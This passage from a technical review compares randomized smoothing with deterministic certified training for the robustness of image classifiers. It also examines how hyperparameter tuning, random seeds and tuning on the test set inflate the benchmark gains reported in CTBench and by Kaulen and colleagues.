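Ensembles also multiply the computation. The five-network ensembles that Sadig and colleagues tested in 2026 need five passes for every noisy copy, unless the procedure can skip some of the networks.

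### Choosing the noise for each image

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to vary the noise level between images without breaking the guarantee. They prove that σ doesn't have to be the same for all images, only constant within the certified ball. Their system therefore uses smoothing twice:

1. A first smoothed network chooses a noise level from a fixed list and certifies a radius within which this choice cannot change.
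2. A second smoothed network classifies the image at that noise level and certifies its own radius.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

Each certificate gets only half of the allowed error probability, but this lowers the cap on the radius at 100,000 copies only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. The larger risk is that an image lies close to the boundary between two noise levels, which makes its final radius small no matter how robust the classification is.

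On CIFAR-10, the method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing to make predictions. Compared with earlier methods that vary the noise, it raised certified accuracy by 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. These gains are relative, so a 20% gain on a certified accuracy of 40% would be eight percentage points. On ImageNet, the gains were 8.6% at radius 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5. Training also takes extra work because the first network has to learn which noise level suits each image. To produce the labels, the researchers certified training images at every level on the list, using only 100 copies each time.

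### What happens when the classifier is used

A smoothing certificate applies to an ideal classifier that uses the exact vote shares. The classifier used in practice estimates them from a limited number of noisy copies of the input and abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

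An attacker can make abstention much more common without leaving the certified ball. If the original image has a vote share of p, an altered image at distance δ may have a share as low as

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ),

which falls to one half at the edge of the ball. The certificate still holds there, because no other class can win, but the classifier may give no answer.

Cohen and colleagues note that a stricter certificate could require a clear majority throughout the ball. With 100 copies, the classifier needs about 67 votes to answer when only two classes receive votes. A true share of 75% produces at least that many votes about 97% of the time, and guaranteeing this share would reduce the certified radius by 0.67σ. With 10,000 copies, a share of 53% is enough and the reduction is less than 0.08σ. Published certified accuracies don't include this reduction, so they are better suited to a system that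 can treat an abstention as a warning than to one that must always answer.

### Converting a radius from one norm to the other

Smoothing and certified training can be compared in one table only if their radii use the same norm. An image with d values needs an ℓ2 certificate of radius ε√d to cover every ℓ∞ change of up to ε. The last column of the table gives the smallest σ that can certify this converted radius in the best case, when the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label.

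| Dataset | Values per image | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius needed | Smallest σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.73 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 0.435 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 1/255 | 0.435 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.40 |

The ℓ2 ball also contains many changes that the ℓ∞ ball doesn't. A radius of 0.435 allows one colour value to change by 111 of its 256 levels, or 100 values by 11 levels each. The smoothed classifier has to be robust to all of these to be certified against changes of two levels.

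No conversion formula can certify a larger ℓ∞ ball from the vote share alone. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any perturbation longer than the certified radius, including one that moves every pixel by ε, some classifier with the same vote share changes its answer. Other kinds of noise don't seem to help either. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that the factor √d is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions.

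Higher resolution increases the factor √d, but it also lets the classifier tolerate more noise. If an image has twice as many pixels in each direction, √d doubles. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double too, and the vote share needed for a given ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This argument assumes the classifier doesn't need the extra detail.

Deterministic ℓ∞ certificates lose just as much when converted to ℓ2. An ℓ∞ certificate for 2/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to 2/255, or about 0.008, while smoothing is usually tested at ℓ2 radii of 0.25 and above. The choice of norm can therefore decide which kind of method looks better.

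### CTBench's comparison with adaptive smoothing

Mao and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 results with the adaptive smoothing of Lyu and colleagues, which they describe as the state of the art for smoothing in the ℓ∞ norm. Adaptive smoothing's best certified accuracy was 51.98% at a radius of 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, compared with 64.41% and 35.41% for MTL-IBP. They call the comparison preliminary but see it as consistent with the literature, in which deterministic methods dominate in this norm.

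The comparison favours methods built for the ℓ∞ norm. MTL-IBP was trained for exactly the perturbations in the test, with a separate network for each radius. The smoothed classifiers had to be robust to perturbations in the larger ℓ2 ball, except to the extent that the adaptive method could reduce this requirement.

That method needs less noise because it hides irrelevant parts of the image. It predicts a mask from a noisy copy, adds fresh noise to the masked image, and classifies a combination of the two noisy images. Hiding three quarters of the pixels halves the noise that the second step needs. This works in the ℓ∞ norm because an attacker can't shift the change allowed on a hidden pixel to a visible one.

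CIFAR-10 images contain little that a mask can hide. At σ = 0.5, Lyu and colleagues report natural accuracies of 64.0% for their method and 63.6% for ordinary smoothing, which differ by less than the variation between seeds. The method does much better when the relevant part of the image is small. It raised certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004 from 45.0% to 79.3% for recognising open mouths in photographs of faces. Lyu and colleagues had not yet combined it with adversarial training or diffusion denoisers, which account for much of smoothing's progress since 2019.

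Lyu and colleagues allowed an error probability of 0.05 per image, 50 times the usual value, which favoured smoothing. Their main CIFAR-10 tests used only 200 images.

### Stronger smoothing results

Other smoothing papers change the result at 2/255. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. "At least" marks a result for an ℓ2 radius slightly larger than necessary, so the true figure for the ℓ∞ radius is the same or higher.

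| Method | Natural | Certified at ℓ∞ 2/255 | Extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP in CTBench | 78.82 | 64.41 | no |
| Adaptive smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 65.47 | 51.98 | no |
| Salman and colleagues, best network | 86.2 | 68.2 | probably |
| Carlini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 only | 85.9 | at least 63.8 | no |
| Carlini and colleagues, pretrained | 91.2 | at least 65.5 | yes |

Salman and colleagues published in 2019, six years before CTBench. They trained on attacks against the smoothed classifier and chose the best of all their networks at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Some of those networks were trained with extra images. Without extra data, their best certified accuracies were 73% at radius 0.25 and 58% at 0.5, which suggests about 62% at 0.435, so the 68.2% probably depends on the extra data.

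The CIFAR-10-only result of Carlini and colleagues is better evidence. It falls from 76.7% at radius 0.25 to 63.8% at 0.5, and linear interpolation gives about 67% at 0.435. That would be higher than MTL-IBP's 64.41% and slightly higher than the 66.04% of the network behind the new verification-competition benchmark. This is only an estimate, and the smoothed classifier uses much larger networks than CNN7. Even so, these results don't support the claim that deterministic methods dominate at 2/255.

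Deterministic methods are still ahead at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Salman and colleagues certified 24% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 without extra data and 25% with it. The ℓ2 ball of that radius just contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, so their result also holds at 8/255, where it is about ten points better than adaptive smoothing and ten points worse than MTL-IBP.

Smoothing does worse at 8/255 because it needs more noise. Certifying an image at 2/255 with σ = 0.25 requires 95.9% of the votes. At 8/255, the same share is enough only if σ is 1.0. In the early results of Cohen and colleagues, that increase in noise lowered natural accuracy by 28 points. Keeping σ at 0.25 doesn't help, because certifying 8/255 would then take trillions of unanimous votes.

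On ImageNet, smoothing also certifies a larger share of images than deterministic methods in the ℓ∞ norm. Carlini and colleagues certified 29.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, which covers every ℓ∞ change up to 1/255. That is about three times the 9.54% that De Palma and colleagues cited for deterministic methods at this ℓ∞ radius on reduced-resolution images.

### Where each family spends its computing time

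The next table compares MTL-IBP in CTBench with ordinary smoothing as Cohen and colleagues ran it, both on CIFAR-10. The times come from different graphics cards, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| | MTL-IBP at 2/255 | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Training | attacks and interval bounds at every step | ordinary training on noisy images |
| One prediction | 1 pass through the network | usually 100 to 10,000 passes |
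| One certificate | 27 seconds on average | 15 seconds |
| Another radius | new verification, and new training for the best result | no extra computation up to the cap |
| Guarantee | certain, if the verifier is sound | at least 99.9% probability for each image |
| What it covers | the network itself | the majority vote over noisy copies |

Certification takes a similar amount of time in both families, so the main difference is how long ordinary prediction takes. At the speed in the table, the kind of network MTL-IBP uses classifies a million images in minutes, while a smoothed classifier with 1,000 noisy copies per image needs about 42 hours. Lipschitz networks are fast at both prediction and certification, since one pass gives both results.

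Randomized-smoothing and deterministic certificates can reasonably share a table if it fixes the norm and radius and gives the error probability, the extra data and the number of passes per prediction. The table should also convert radii between norms in both directions or state which norm the application requires. A user who needs quick answers may prefer MTL-IBP at 2/255 even if a smoothed classifier certifies a few per cent more images. For large photographs, where certified training has made little progress, smoothing's extra passes may be worthwhile.

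## How much of a reported advance comes from tuning?

Every certified-training method has hyperparameters, settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the weight on each part of the loss. Authors usually tune a new method carefully but copy the scores of older methods from papers whose authors may have tuned less, so part of the new method's lead may come from tuning. Mao et al. and Kaulen et al. each tested this by retuning old and new methods together.

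### What retuning did for old and new methods

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues kept the optimiser, learning rate and training schedule fixed and searched over a grid of other settings. They tried six sizes of weight penalty, four values of the weight w on the robust loss (0.7 to 1) and six values of a factor that scales the gradient in TAPS. For SABR, they started from the published value of λ, the ratio of the small box's size to the full ball's, and raised it in steps of 0.1 if many images were still classified correctly under attack but could not be certified. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this search took up to 250 evaluations.

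The table gives the change in certified accuracy from the published result to CTBench's, in percentage points.

| Method | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet 1/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | +0.31 | +0.70 | +3.14 | +0.31 | +1.95 | +1.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | +0.45 | +0.92 | +3.14 | −0.79 | +4.21 | +1.59 |
| SABR | +0.18 | +0.28 | +0.77 | +0.21 | +0.50 | +0.39 |
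| TAPS | +0.13 | +0.33 | −0.29 | +0.15 | +0.76 | +0.22 |
| STAPS | +0.10 | +0.13 | +1.23 | +0.46 | +0.15 | +0.41 |
| MTL-IBP | −0.01 | +0.28 | +1.17 | −0.03 | +1.64 | +0.61 |

Retuning raised certified accuracy in 26 of the 30 cases, and the two oldest methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, gained the most. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP's published score was 2.5 points below SABR's, but its retuned score is 1.2 points above it.

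On MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues express the best method's advantage over IBP as a relative reduction in certified error, the share of images without a certificate. In the literature, the error was 6.90% for IBP and 6.38% for the best newer methods. In CTBench, it is 6.20% for IBP and 6.05% for TAPS. The advantage therefore fell from

6.90/6.38 − 1 = 8.15%  to  6.20/6.05 − 1 = 2.48%.

This formula divides by the best method's error, but a reduction is usually measured against the starting value. Dividing by IBP's error instead gives 7.5% and 2.4%. The lead shrank from 52 images in 10,000 to 15. Averaged over three seeds, the lead is 8 images.

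These gains come partly from tuning and partly from CTBench's changes to the code and the verifier. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the only case that Mao and colleagues broke down, new settings account for 0.62 of the 0.70 points gained. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier may matter more. Complete verification adds 1.77 points on CTBench's network, which would be over half of the 3.14-point gain if the published score came from interval bounds.

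Errors in copying scores can be as large as the gains from tuning. Mao and colleagues list SABR's original result on MNIST at radius 0.3 as 93.40%, while Kaulen and colleagues list 92.98%. This difference of 0.42 percentage points is larger than SABR's gain from retuning.

### Why one setting per method misleads

Retuning can raise certified accuracy by giving up natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, five of the six methods had lower natural accuracy in CTBench than the published figure. CROWN-IBP gained 3.1 points of certified accuracy and lost 3.9 points of natural accuracy. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and regard improvements in natural accuracy as a bonus.

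One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. CTBench's CROWN-IBP network doesn't dominate the published one, so we can't tell from these two results alone whether the method improved or only traded some of one measure for the other.

The choice of a single network can also determine which method scores higher. The table gives results, in per cent, for three networks from each of two Pareto fronts that Kaulen and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255.

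| Network | Natural | Certified | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, highest natural accuracy | 83.10 | 60.03 | 143.13 |
| SABR, middle of the front | 81.96 | 64.11 | 146.07 |
| SABR, highest certified accuracy | 79.90 | 64.49 | 144.39 |
| MTL-IBP, highest natural accuracy | 81.54 | 62.82 | 144.36 |
| MTL-IBP, middle of the front | 79.87 | 64.54 | 144.41 |
| MTL-IBP, highest certified accuracy | 79.10 | 64.61 | 143.71 |

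MTL-IBP wins by 0.12 points on certified accuracy alone, which was CTBench's objective. Among these six networks, SABR wins by 1.7 points on the sum of natural and certified accuracy, the objective that De Palma and colleagues used. The natural accuracy lost for each point of certified accuracy gained also varies along the front. From SABR's first network to its second, natural accuracy falls by 1.1 points and certified accuracy rises by 4.1. From the second to the third, natural accuracy falls by 2.1 points and certified accuracy rises by only 0.4.

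### How the 2026 protocol works

Kaulen and colleagues propose comparing whole Pareto fronts, found by the same automated search for every method. The search for one method on one benchmark works as follows:

1. Set a range for every hyperparameter. IBP has 12 to tune, CROWN-IBP 13, and SABR and MTL-IBP 14 each. They include the optimiser, the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius and the method's own trade-off settings.
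2. Train ten networks with random settings.
3. Measure each network's natural accuracy and the share of images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN can certify.
4. Fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to each of the two accuracies. The models predict the accuracies for untried settings and estimate how uncertain the predictions are.
5. Train a network with the settings that promise the largest expected increase in the front's hypervolume, measure it, and update the models. Continue until the run has trained 100 networks.
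6. Do three such runs with different random seeds and merge their fronts.
7. If the merged front has more than five networks, group those with nearly equal accuracies and pick one from each group at random.
8. Run complete verification on the chosen networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, and build the final front from the results.

Step 5 lets the search improve both accuracies without fixing how much each one matters. Suppose the front contains one network with 80% natural and 60% certified accuracy. The front's hypervolume is then 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. A network with 76% and 64% would add 0.76 × 0.04, or about 0.03, to the hypervolume. A network with 76% and 58% would add nothing, because the existing network is better on both measures.

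The search also sets minimum accuracies of 60% natural and 40% certified for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Without them, SABR and MTL-IBP could turn into ordinary adversarial training, which gives high natural accuracy and almost no certificates. Step 7 groups networks that are less than 0.05 apart. This presumably means 0.05 percentage points, since a threshold of five points would have merged most of a front into one group.

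### What the wider search found

The table compares CTBench's networks with networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their fronts. Each entry gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Setting | Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
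| CIFAR-10 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
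| TinyImageNet 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

SABR improved most on TinyImageNet, where natural accuracy rose by 11.5 points and certified accuracy by 6.5. CTBench used a ratio λ of 0.4, while the search found 0.001, which shrinks the box for the interval bounds to about a thousandth of the full radius. CTBench's procedure couldn't have found this value because it only raised λ from the published one.

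The training settings behind the CROWN-IBP result at 2/255 also lie outside CTBench's grid. Kaulen and colleagues found a network whose weight on the ordinary loss for clean images stayed above 0.6 throughout training. The highest weight in CTBench's grid was 0.3, and its best CROWN-IBP network used 0. Gowal and colleagues included this loss when they introduced IBP training, but later work dropped it.

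Part of the CROWN-IBP gain comes from using a different version of the method. CTBench used loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the whole loss at once instead of each margin. Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because results were better without it. On TinyImageNet, where they apparently kept it, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy is almost the same as in CTBench.

The two studies also differ in verifier, hardware and batch size, which was 512 images on CIFAR-10 in the newer study instead of 128. The larger batches probably lowered the newer results, since Kaulen and colleagues had seen in preliminary tests that they reduce performance.

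A test within one codebase gives clearer evidence that settings matter. Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR at 2/255 with its published settings and measured 79.66% natural accuracy and 64.06% adversarial accuracy, which is the upper limit on that network's certified accuracy with any verifier. Their tuned SABR network with 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy is therefore better on both measures, by 2.3 points on natural accuracy. CROWN-IBP with published settings reached 67.26% natural and at most 57.82% certified accuracy. The tuned CROWN-IBP network is 9 points better on natural accuracy and at least 3 points better on certified accuracy, though loss fusion may again explain part of this.

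The next table shows how far retuning changed MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy over the two oldest methods, in percentage points.

| Setting | Lead over | Published | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.3 | IBP | 0.52 | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| MNIST 0.3 | CROWN-IBP | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | IBP | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.55 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 9.27 | 7.30 | 3.60 |
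| CIFAR-10 8/255 | IBP | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 2.06 | 2.82 | 0.86 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | IBP | 8.22 | 7.91 | 9.07 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 8.16 | 5.59 | 8.47 |

At 2/255, about four fifths of MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP remains after retuning, but less than half of its lead over CROWN-IBP does. On TinyImageNet, its leads grow slightly because retuning improved MTL-IBP too. Its small leads over IBP on MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255 disappear.

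The wider search sometimes did worse than CTBench's grid. On MNIST at 0.3, the selected CROWN-IBP network has 93.25% certified accuracy, compared with 93.90% in CTBench, although a shorter time limit for the verifier may explain some of this. At 8/255, SABR's highest certified accuracy is 34.96%, below CTBench's 35.34%, probably because the search allowed λ only up to 0.5, while CTBench's network used 0.7. The range for λ therefore leaves out a value from the literature, although Kaulen and colleagues say their ranges cover all of them. Their SABR network with the highest certified accuracy has λ at the upper limit. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's α is at its lower limit of 0.001, so a smaller value might do better.

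### How large must a gain be?

Every score has a sampling error. For a certified accuracy of 64% on 10,000 test images, the standard error is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 10,000) = 0.48 points.

Two methods scoring near 64% on separate samples of this size would have to differ by about 1.3 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

The threshold is lower for methods tested on the same images, because the uncertainty comes only from images that one network certifies and the other doesn't. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six networks certified each image. At 2/255, these counts imply that an average pair disagrees on about 15% of images. The standard error of the difference is then about √(0.15 / 10,000), or 0.39 points, so a difference of about 0.8 points is significant. Two very similar networks may disagree less, which would lower the threshold.

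Published advances are often smaller than this. At 2/255, the original papers report 62.84% for SABR, 62.98% for STAPS and 63.24% for MTL-IBP, differences of 14 and 26 images. At 8/255, where the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.7 points, MTL-IBP's published score of 35.44% is only 0.47 points, or 47 images, above IBP's 34.97%. But sampling error can't explain SABR's published ten-point lead over IBP at 2/255.

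### Lucky seeds

Retraining with the same settings but a different random seed also changes the score. In CTBench, the standard deviation of certified accuracy over three seeds reaches 0.68 points, for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues report a maximum of 0.5 points.

A search that trains each setting once tends to choose settings that happened to get a good seed. CTBench's results show signs of this. Its main score is higher than the average over three seeds in 23 of the 30 combinations of method and benchmark, where chance would give about 15. For IBP at 2/255, the main score is 55.99% and the average is 55.32%, so using the average reduces the gain over the literature from 3.14 to 2.47 points.

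Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their 2/255 fronts with three seeds each. The averages no longer form a front, because some settings now dominate others. They acknowledge that lucky settings can enter a front while settings that are better on average miss out. They give three reasons why this doesn't undermine their results:

- Training every setting several times during the search would take too much computation.
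- The final evaluation uses test images that the networks never saw in training.
- They count a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points.

The second reason doesn't resolve the problem, because the same test images were used to choose the settings. The third sets too low a threshold. If two methods are equally good and each has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.7. That difference will exceed 0.5 points about half the time, or about one time in six if each method's standard deviation is 0.25. Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the true value is 0.5, the estimate can easily fall anywhere between 0.1 and 1.0.

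Repeated training takes less compute if it is limited to the networks on the final front. Training ten networks with five seeds each takes 50 runs, compared with 300 for the search. The front could then be drawn from each network's average results.

### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues say that researchers in certified training commonly choose settings by their scores on the test set. They call this clearly problematic but did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

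The winning settings may suit those particular images. Schröder (2024), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, warns generally that trying many settings can select one that fits the validation procedure too closely and does worse on new data. The sampling error above roughly indicates the size of this effect. If ten settings produce equally good networks, and any two of them disagree on 15% of images, the best score among the ten will be about 0.4 points too high on average. With 100 such settings, the figure rises to about 0.7 points.

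To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10, using a random fifth of the training images as a validation set, and evaluated the resulting networks on the test set. The fronts tuned on the test set strictly dominated those tuned on the validation set for all four methods at 2/255, and in most cases at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

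This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of test-set tuning. Holding back a fifth of the training images for validation leaves 40,000 to train on instead of 50,000, and Kaulen and colleagues don't mention retraining on the full set with the chosen settings. In the documentation example for their software library, RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN*, the user splits off a validation set, runs the search, loads the best network and tests it without retraining. The experiments may have followed a different procedure, but if they followed this one, some of the measured difference probably comes from the smaller training set.

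Training on less data would lower the scores even if tuning on the test set gave no advantage. The drop could be large, because Mao and colleagues often saw strong overfitting with published settings, and smaller training sets usually make overfitting worse. Retraining networks with the validation-tuned settings on all 50,000 images and testing them once could separate the two effects. Any remaining gap to the test-tuned networks would come from choosing settings on the test set.

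Test-set tuning affects comparisons between methods less than it affects absolute scores, provided that each method gets the same number of trials. The comparison becomes unfair when researchers try hundreds of settings for a new method on the test set but copy the older scores from papers that tried only a few. A published score can also overstate how well a method performs with the settings used and still be lower than the method can achieve with better settings. The finding about test-set tuning is therefore consistent with Kaulen and colleagues' other claim, that earlier evaluations often underestimated certified-training methods, especially older ones.

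One remedy that needs no extra training runs is to draw a new split between training and validation data for each hyperparameter setting. Schneider, in a thesis on hyperparameter optimisation, found that this improves performance on new data. A setting can then no longer be selected just for fitting one particular validation set.

### Networks that the search can miss

The search ranks networks by fast checks, which agree only loosely with complete verification for MTL-IBP at 2/255. This could disadvantage methods whose networks are robust but hard to verify. For example, CROWN-IBP certifies only 23.31% of images for CTBench's MTL-IBP network, which is below the search's 40% minimum. The search would therefore have rejected that network unless the tighter CROWN bounds had certified many more images.

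The bias disadvantages SABR and MTL-IBP, so it could partly explain why Kaulen and colleagues conclude that recent advances are smaller than claimed. At 2/255 the effect is probably modest, because the search still found an MTL-IBP network that dominates CTBench's. Kaulen and colleagues reply that fully testing the fast checks would require complete verification of every network, which is infeasible, and that the search's success shows that the checks capture the most important differences. That success is good evidence that the checks can find strong settings for each method, but it doesn't establish that they treat all methods equally.

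The minimum accuracies also limit the comparison, because a user who would accept 35% certified accuracy at 2/255 in return for much higher natural accuracy can't tell from these fronts which method to choose.

### What the search costs

For the standard network, the reported search times for the four methods total about 880 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 1,250 at 8/255, 410 on MNIST at 0.3 and 5,400 on TinyImageNet. Complete verification of the fronts took about as long again in total. Each experiment used one H100 graphics card, so the whole comparison would take a single card almost two years.

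Kaulen and colleagues advise shortening the verifier's time limit before reducing the number of trials. They find that 50 trials per run usually approximate the final front well, but stopping there could have changed one comparison. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's hypervolume after 50 trials was 0.113 and SABR's was 0.103. After 100 trials, MTL-IBP's was about 0.114, while SABR's had risen to 0.112. CROWN-IBP at 2/255 gained almost 3% in its last 25 trials, so it might have improved further with more trials.

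A much smaller search can be enough when good settings are already known. Kaulen and colleagues took the published MTL-IBP settings for CIFAR-10 and varied only α, over 20 values between 0.000001 and 1. The joint search used 300 training runs per radius, 15 times as many as this sweep. Under fast verification, its fronts were competitive with the sweep's at both radii and in places better at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues point out that the sweep relies on settings that experts had already spent time and computation finding, and that it works only for methods with a single trade-off parameter. For a new method or dataset, no such settings exist. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, however, the sweep would let a small research group report a front instead of a single network.

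Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) published 145 networks from the final fronts, with their reported accuracies, in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*. Other groups can run a different verifier on these networks, or test them on new images to see how much of each score depends on the original test set.
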